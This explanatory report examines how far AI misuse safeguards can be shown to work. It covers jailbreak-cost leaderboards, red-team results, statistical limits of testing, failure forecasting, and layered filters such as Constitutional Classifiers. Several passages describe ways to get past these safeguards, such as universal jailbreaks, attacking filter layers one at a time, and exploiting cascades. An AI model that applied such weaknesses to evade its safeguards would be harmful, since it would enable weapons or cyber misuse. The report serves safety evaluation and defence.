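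Two tests are weak evidence for a trend, and AISI found much less progress in open-weight models and outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and in a public competition capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences, so safeguards will not necessarily improve as models become more capable.

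Seven hours is also only one working day. AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who gets the finished jailbreak from an expert may need only minutes. AISI counted how often the model complied with harmful requests, without checking whether a novice could use the answers.

FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the method behind the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They then estimated the spending needed by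 an attacker who had the toolkit.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI's researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some built from parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. Because FAR.AI tested all four models in the same way, this gap is better evidence than a comparison between companies' own tests. The results also help regulators, because every weakness found belongs to a known type that other developers already defend against.

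The dollar amounts mean less. They are based on an attacker who does little more than run the toolkit, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks. It describes the figures as a measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find, not a market price. Attackers who share a jailbreak can also split its cost, so a $14,000 jailbreak shared by fifty people would cost each of them $280.

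FAR.AI points out that an attacker can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If all four models could help equally well with an attack, someone with $100 would use Grok 4.5, and doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would not prevent the attack. Attackers can use a public ranking to pick the model. Stronger safeguards matter most when the better-protected model is also much more capable, because jailbreaking a less capable one is then a poor substitute.

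### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything in FAR.AI's test, but not AISI's attacks. According to OpenAI, AISI reported jailbreaks over several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix them. In every round up to the model's release in July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without making the model less capable. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, despite OpenAI's efforts to fix those already reported. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

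The results are compatible because the attackers were so different. AISI's experts could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the program that judged each conversation. They also saw immediately how the filters had classified every message, so they could tell whether each attempt had brought them closer to success. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques. FAR.AI also published about three weeks after OpenAI's report, and by then OpenAI may have fixed weaknesses that would have changed FAR.AI's results.

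A real attacker would probably fall between the two, with less information than AISI but possibly more skill and patience than FAR.AI assumed. The money and time needed to break GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore vary widely. A developer could quote $14,000 to reassure the public and a critic could quote "hours", but neither figure means much without a description of the attacker.

A third result comes from OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in hours on an A100 AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same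 jailbreak no longer worked on any task. This shows that OpenAI repaired a known weakness, but it does not predict how well the safeguards would resist a jailbreak designed after the repair.

OpenAI also argues that occasional successes matter less because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It claims that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each exchange would face exponentially rising effort. This holds if every refusal forces the attacker to start again. With a 50% chance of success at each of ten steps, such an attacker would need about 1,000 runs on average to get through all ten in a row. An attacker who could retry a single step would need only about 20 tries in total. In either case, a universal jailbreak removes most of the effort, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking those.

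### Cheaper attackers

Measures of effort are useful for comparing safeguards tested in the same way and for checking whether a safeguard would stop a particular kind of attacker. They can also provide one input to an estimate of uplift, the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguard, but not the other inputs.

AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few well-defended models have today will eventually become widely available. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this, which gives hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can always break it.

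The delay a safeguard causes depends on what an attacker's labour costs. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, or $15,000. If an AI system can do 90 of those hours for $5 each, the cost falls to $1,950, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Some of this labour has already been automated. FAR.AI's toolkit assembles jailbreaks automatically, and an automated attack has defeated filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. AI systems are also taking over more of the skilled work. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks they could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months.

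Defenders also benefit from cheap automated labour. OpenAI says it will keep running its automated search for as long as GPT-5.6 is in use, and it can test its safeguards with information that outsiders lack. It can also repair a weakness for every user at once, but an attacker needs to find only one that OpenAI has missed. Nobody yet knows which side gains more. Until that is clear, a regulator who required a jailbreak to cost at least $14,000 would have to repeat the test regularly, using the cheapest capable attacker available at the time.

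## Whether very low failure rates can be shown by testing

Even after a developer has decided which attackers to defend against, it can test a safeguard only a limited number of times. If 14 of 1,000 harmful requests get through, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is between 0.8% and 2.3%. If none get through, the rate could be zero, or it could be one in 10,000 and the test was too small to reveal it. The developer could not determine from that test whether the safeguard met a limit of one in a million.

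### What a test without failures can prove

If a safeguard gets through n independent trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

It follows from the formula for repeated attempts. A safeguard with failure rate p survives n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

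(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were any higher, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule when a feared side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

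| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 requests | 300 requests |
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests |
| 1 in a million requests | 3 million requests |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly three billion hours. No manufacturer can wait that long, so aviation engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts.

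A safeguard also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in a million requests on average, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. If it fails once in ten million, it has about a 74% chance. A developer who sees a single failure can still make the claim, but only after about 4.7 million trials in total.

Three million requests is a manageable number for a language model. If each takes ten seconds and the developer runs 1,000 at a time, the test takes a little over eight hours. The harder part is meeting the rule's assumptions, and model testing tends to break all of them:

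- **Trials are independent.** Suppose a developer writes 3,000 questions and rewords each one 1,000 times. If the wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the three million requests are worth little more than 3,000 trials, which can rule out only a rate of one in 1,000.
- **The test resembles real use.** Attackers who adapt will send requests unlike those in the test.
- **The safeguard stays the same.** A developer that patches its filters every day has a slightly different safeguard every day. Strictly speaking, it should start counting again after each patch.
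- **Somebody notices every failure.** People can't read three million answers, so the developer has to rely on a program to judge them.

### The limits of testing software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before it failed. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

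Testers can repair each fault they find, measure how much the program improves and extrapolate the trend, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

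Testers find the easy faults first, so each improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose average time between failures grew to less than four times its earlier length while total testing time grew to almost twelve times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so testers can trust each repair only after a long run without failures.

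Butler and Finelli found one exception: a system that receives inputs far more slowly than testers can supply them. Their test times are so long partly because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and each input is a chance to fail. If a system received only one input a month and testers could try one every tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They thought this exception would rarely help with the real-time systems they studied. A chatbot is closer to it, because its developer can run many copies cheaply and state the acceptable failure rate per request. However, Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it, and this is true of chatbots too.

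### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe about a program after watching it run without failure for t₀ hours. If the observer knows nothing else about it, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

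Observers usually know something else, such as who wrote the program and how. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong that evidence would have to be. In one of their examples, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

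One possible source is the record of the development method. If n earlier products all met their reliability target, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next one will meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, a new one still has an estimated 8% chance of missing its target, even if it closely resembles them. Mathematical proof is another source of evidence, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a combination of good evidence can support a somewhat stronger claim than testing alone, but not one that is stronger by several orders of magnitude.

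They therefore recommended designing systems that don't depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also contains a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests.

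A misuse safeguard can have prior evidence of this kind too. Before running any tests, a developer that has removed dangerous knowledge from the training data has reason to expect few harmful answers. A long record of similar safeguards holding up would be another reason, but AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the subject about 20 years later and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very large tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to questions such as whether testers could trust the program that checked the outputs. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers had credited them with figures such as one in 10,000. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and anyone who claims a failure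 rate should also state their confidence in it.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures wastes information, because the developer records the same result for a refused request whether it had a one in 500 chance of getting a harmful answer or a one in a billion chance. In 2024 Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, forecast how likely a model was to produce a particular token in response to artificially generated prompts. In 2025 Jones and colleagues forecast broader kinds of behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

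A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws out a given harmful behaviour. A developer can measure this by sending the same request many times. The developer can also calculate the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation but misses other wordings of the same answer.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows. They convert each probability p into a score:

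score = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. This is one of the patterns statisticians expect in the extremes of large samples. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −log p for the worst request by a roughly constant factor. In the invented example below, it falls by a quarter each time. The developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

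| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the worst request | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

No request in the test had more than a one in a million chance of working, but the developer should expect a million requests to include one that works about once in 340 tries.

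To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

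The method did better in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled many answers to each request and checked them for useful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were also right three times out of four about whether any request would work more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the method over that distance, though they argue that reaching billions takes only a little more extrapolation. Their attackers didn't adapt, and the requests after the simulated release came from the same source as those in the test. A developer could reduce this last problem by updating the forecast with real traffic, as they suggest. A forecast that failures will exceed the limit is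 a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because attackers can send kinds of requests that it doesn't cover.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

An attacker can also send the same request again and again. The share of requests that have worked at least once then grows with the number of attempts, and researchers have tried to extrapolate that curve. Its shape depends on how much the requests differ. Suppose request A works 10% of the time and request B 0.1% of the time:

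| Attempts at each request | Chance that A has never worked | Chance that B has never worked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 37% | 18% |

For each request, the chance that no attempt has yet succeeded falls exponentially, by the same percentage with every further attempt. The average of these chances falls much more slowly after the first few dozen attempts, because by then only B is likely to have had no successful attempt. Someone who knew only that an average of about 5% of single attempts succeed would expect fewer than 1% of requests to withstand 100 attempts, but the true figure is 45%.

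When many requests differ in difficulty, the share that has not yet worked can follow a power law, falling by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Suppose that, on each attempt, 900 of 1,000 requests work 10% of the time, 90 work 1% of the time, nine work 0.1% of the time and one works 0.01% of the time. About 405 will not have worked after ten attempts each, 42 after 100 and four after 1,000.

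Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a power law appears only if there are enough very difficult requests, in the right proportions. In earlier data on 159 harmful requests to several leading models, they found that the success rate for each request followed the exponential pattern, while the average for most models followed a power law. The exception was a small Llama model that complied with every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very difficult requests left to slow the decline.

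To extrapolate the curve, a developer therefore has to know how many requests are very difficult, and those are the hardest to measure. If it sends each request 1,000 times, it usually can't distinguish one that works once in 100,000 attempts from one that works once in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests that are too difficult to measure and fit a distribution to all the success rates, including that group. On artificial data with a known answer, their error in estimating the curve's steepness was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line directly.

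The curve may not be a true power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, reports that its steepness changes as attempts accumulate. In his model the decline gradually speeds up, so a developer that extended a straight line from a small test would think the safeguard stronger than it is. His model, fitted to results from up to 100 attempts per request, predicted the results at 10,000. The test used small open models and covered only independent attempts, not attacks that build on earlier refusals.

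### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

All of these methods depend on deciding which answers are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. The third method uses a language model to judge whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

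One kind of attack had the highest success rate of the eight according to keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest according to the model judge (2.7%). When the researchers read a sample of 50 answers from one of the models, 31 only restated the request, without refusing it or giving any help. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the model judge. Although the classifier was stricter than the judge on average, it gave one kind of attack a higher rate (62.7% against 2.7%) and another a lower one (0% against 37.3%).

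The number of attempts also affected how the attacks ranked. On one model, an attack that could use up to 25 answers per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while another that used a single answer succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. They also changed how the first attack organised its attempts, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

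In another experiment, the researchers sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama model with no attack at all. When they sent each request once, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. When they sent each request 100 times, every request got at least one answer that passed keyword matching, and the model judge found a harmful answer to half of them. The researchers put the share at about 42% after reading the answers informally. The first result was weak evidence of a low failure rate because, by the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure can't rule out a rate of nearly 6%. If all the requests were equally difficult, a failure rate of about 0.7% per attempt would let half of them succeed within 100 attempts.

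The study is small, and the researchers did not check their model judge against a large set of human ratings. The attacks and models they tested are also not the ones that matter most for a release decision. But scoring errors become more serious as the failure rate falls. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a million requests, and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a test of three million requests, the judge will flag about 3,000 answers, and people will have to read them all to find the three or so real failures.

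Missed failures are worse, because nobody goes looking for them. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the developer can compensate by running twice as many trials, but no number of trials will reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none.

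### What a developer can claim today

A developer can show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence by sending 3,000 independent requests to a fixed version of its model, having people read every answer, and finding no failures. Showing a rate of at most one in a million takes three million trials, which is feasible if a program judges the answers. Both results apply only to requests drawn from the same source as the test requests. Even a large volume of real traffic is a poor substitute for a test, because most requests are harmless and many failures go undetected.

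The developer's confidence in the claim also can't exceed its confidence in the test. To allow for this, Littlewood and Strigini suggest assuming the worst whenever an assumption turns out to be false. If the developer is 90% sure that its judge and its sample of requests are sound, a test result with 95% statistical confidence supports the claim with only about 86% confidence. More trials could raise the 95% to 99.9%, but the overall confidence would stay just below 90%. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by checking its judge against human readers than by sending more requests.

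A developer can forecast failure rates one or two orders of magnitude beyond what it tested, with roughly a 70 to 85% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true rate. That accuracy was measured in experiments with attackers who did not adapt.

When attackers adapt, it makes more sense to count whole attacks than individual requests, which leaves far fewer trials. If 30 independent teams each spend a month attacking a safeguard and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. Reducing that limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 teams, probably more than any developer could hire.

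Testing can't establish that a system meets a limit such as one disaster in ten million years, because that would require observing 30 million years without a disaster. A developer that claims to meet the limit also has to rely on a risk model, and the claim is no more certain than that model's inputs.

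## Whether several layers of safeguards multiply their protection

A developer that cannot test a safeguard millions of times might combine several safeguards that are easier to test. If each of two filters misses 1 harmful request in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 in 10,000. A third such filter would reduce that to 1 in a million. Aviation engineers reach their one-in-a-billion figures similarly, by combining the failure rates of parts that fail far more often.

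Multiplying the filters' miss rates works only if the filters fail independently, and testing each one separately doesn't show whether they do. A developer who wanted to show by testing that a pair of filters misses at most 1 request in 10,000 would have to send about 30,000 requests through both without a joint miss, as many as for a single filter with the same target. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. They think the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to replace an experiment.

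### The beta factor

Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common-cause failures, such as the dirty fuel that could stop both diesel generators in the earlier reactor example. They divide each layer's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that defeat every layer, and the rest affect one layer at a time. If each layer fails with probability q, two layers fail together with a probability of about

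βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1 in 100 and a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is less than 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1.1 in 1,000, more than ten times the rate for independent layers.

| Layers, each failing once in 100 | No failures shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
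| Three | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of failures have shared causes, a third layer makes almost no difference, because those causes defeat it too. The developer would gain far more by finding out what the first two layers have in common.

### Shared failures in reactors

Nuclear engineers try to reduce β through separation and diversity. Separation means putting redundant equipment in different places, with different supplies, so that one fire or flood can't reach all of it. Diversity means using equipment that works in different ways, such as a steam-driven pump to back up electric ones.

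Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of shared failures at American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the latest estimates from it. They use a more detailed relative of the beta factor, which counts how often exactly two units fail, exactly three, and so on:

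α_k = failure events that disable k units ÷ all failure events

The estimated share of electric pumps' failures to start that disable two pumps at once is about 1.1%. It is 3.5% for causes in the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for faults in design or manufacture. Problems that begin inside one component, such as wear, are less likely to affect its neighbours. The analysts' starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, are two to three times higher than their general ones, before adjustment for the records of particular equipment.

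American plants reported about 33 shared failures a year between 1997 and 2001 and about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Complete shared failures fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues warn that the estimates are becoming harder to make because there are so few new cases. The laboratory is also studying whether plant records could support similar estimates for digital control systems, whose redundant channels may run software that does the same job.

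A jailbreak is more like debris in the cooling water than a worn bearing in one pump, because the same request reaches every layer. A developer that used the 1.1% for pumps as its β would probably be too optimistic about its filters. To estimate its own β, it would need records of which layers failed on the same attacks.

### Programs written separately

By the 1980s, some engineers were using diversity in software as well. Airbus controlled the slats and flaps of its A310 with two programs on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Neither arrangement helps if both programs make the same mistake.

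Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), measured how often that happens. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

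The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independence would have led Knight and Leveson to expect about 127. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The published counts also make it possible to work out how much a second program would have helped:

| | Failures per million cases |
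|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Two programs on the same case, observed average | 13 |
| Two programs on the same case, if independent | 0.4 |

Adding a second program would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 54 on average, if the system could stop safely whenever the two disagreed. With independent failures, the factor would have been about 1,900. The reduction fell this far short even though less than 2% of an average program's failures coincided with those of any one other program.

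About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others had. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Alternatively, ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

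The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The main practical obstacle to the method used to be the cost of writing every program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models now write code cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

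### What a model and its filters have in common

A model, its filters and the monitors that review its traffic often come from one developer, which may build them from similar models and train them on overlapping data. The developer's staff also decide what counts as dangerous. If they leave a dangerous substance off their list, every layer trained from that list may miss questions about it. Buying a filter from another company would remove some of this overlap, but that company's staff could still overlook the same substance, just as students at different universities made the same mistakes.

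Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to judge, and each of two filters misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 1% of all harmful requests, and multiplying those rates suggests that 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But even if the filters' mistakes on the hard requests are unrelated, both miss 1% of the hard requests, which is 1 in 1,000 of all harmful requests. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets 1 in 100 past both filters.

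Attackers may not have to defeat every layer at once, either. FAR.AI found in 2025 that layered safeguards can be much weaker when an attacker can work on the layers one at a time. If finding a weakness in each of two layers takes 1,000 attempts, finding both separately takes about 2,000, whereas finding both at once, without feedback on each layer, could take a million. A developer can make it harder to attack the layers separately by not revealing which one blocked a request.

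### Two filters around one model

Anthropic's first large test of layered filters measured both the protection they added and their drawbacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model produce thousands of examples of each kind, varied the wording, and trained two filters on the results. The input filter checks the request, and the output filter scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers made both filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the filters protected.

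The researchers invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of that participant's reports.

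To measure what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' attacks against different combinations:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even without protection, only 16% of the attacks succeeded, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer useful. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input filter then stopped six in seven of those remaining, and the output filter stopped three quarters of the rest.

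These figures show that the output filter helped, but not that the two filters fail independently. To establish that, one would also need to know what share of all attacks the output filter lets through when used alone. If that share were a quarter, the output filter would perform the same whether or not the input filter had already failed. If it were only 5%, an attack that had got past the input filter would be five times as likely as an average attack to get past the output filter.

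One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions. The researchers traced this to a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Engineers would call such a bug a common cause, since it can make any number of good filters useless.

The system that people attacked was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The researchers then built a cheaper system from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to block chemical-weapons questions. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than a model without filters, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, but the thousands of hours of human attacks tested only the first system.

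Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much their filters would hinder someone carrying out a long scientific process. They assumed that this person would have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, matching their best participant's success rate, and would otherwise get only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would then be about 0.6%. This calculation again assumes independence, here between steps, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. In their test, some questions were much easier to get answered than others, so a process made up of easier questions would be much less protected.

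### A cheaper system in stages

Anthropic's researchers later found that the two filters shared a weakness. Each read only one side of the conversation, and some attacks made the request and the answer look harmless when read separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request, then looked for ways to get the same protection with less computation.

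Their final system uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that 5.5%, the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight and blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
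|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teams spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in even half the usual detail.

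The cost savings are large and easy to verify, but the gains in robustness are less certain. If the final system were no better than the original pair, red teams would still have found one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The final system's result is also consistent with its being no better than the two-filter cascade in the third row. The counts also don't cover everything attackers can do, since an automated attack later defeated filters of this family.

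The single filter in the second row had a lower rate of vulnerabilities than the original pair, though that difference could also be chance. If it is real, one filter that reads the whole conversation is better than two that each read half, so the number of layers would be a poor guide to safety.

Stages are also different from layers. When either of two filters can block a request, an attacker has to get past both. In a cascade, the second filter never checks what the first one lets through, so getting past the first is enough. Suppose two independent filters each miss 1% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate requests:

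| Rule | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the request | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Block only if both filters flag it | About 2% | 0.01% |

A cascade follows the second rule, which multiplies the protection against false refusals but not against attacks. Developers compensate by setting the first stage to flag far more traffic than they intend to block. This is why Anthropic's probe escalates more than a hundred times as much traffic as the system refuses.

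The paper's best evidence for diversity comes from combining the probe with an external filter. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and found that the probe's scores agreed less with the external filter's than two external filters' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the filter's also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of external filters did. The researchers had trained the probe on the same kind of data as the filter, so the difference probably comes from the probe reading the model's internal activity instead of the text. But they chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the results somewhat, and none of those attackers had been trying to defeat this combination.

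### Layers that act after a breach

Bans, monitoring and rapid patching take effect after an attacker has started, and sometimes after the filters have failed. They can be more independent of the existing filters than another filter would be, because they use different information. A filter checks one exchange in a fraction of a second, while a monitor can compare weeks of requests from the same account, and an investigator can follow up a tip from outside the company.

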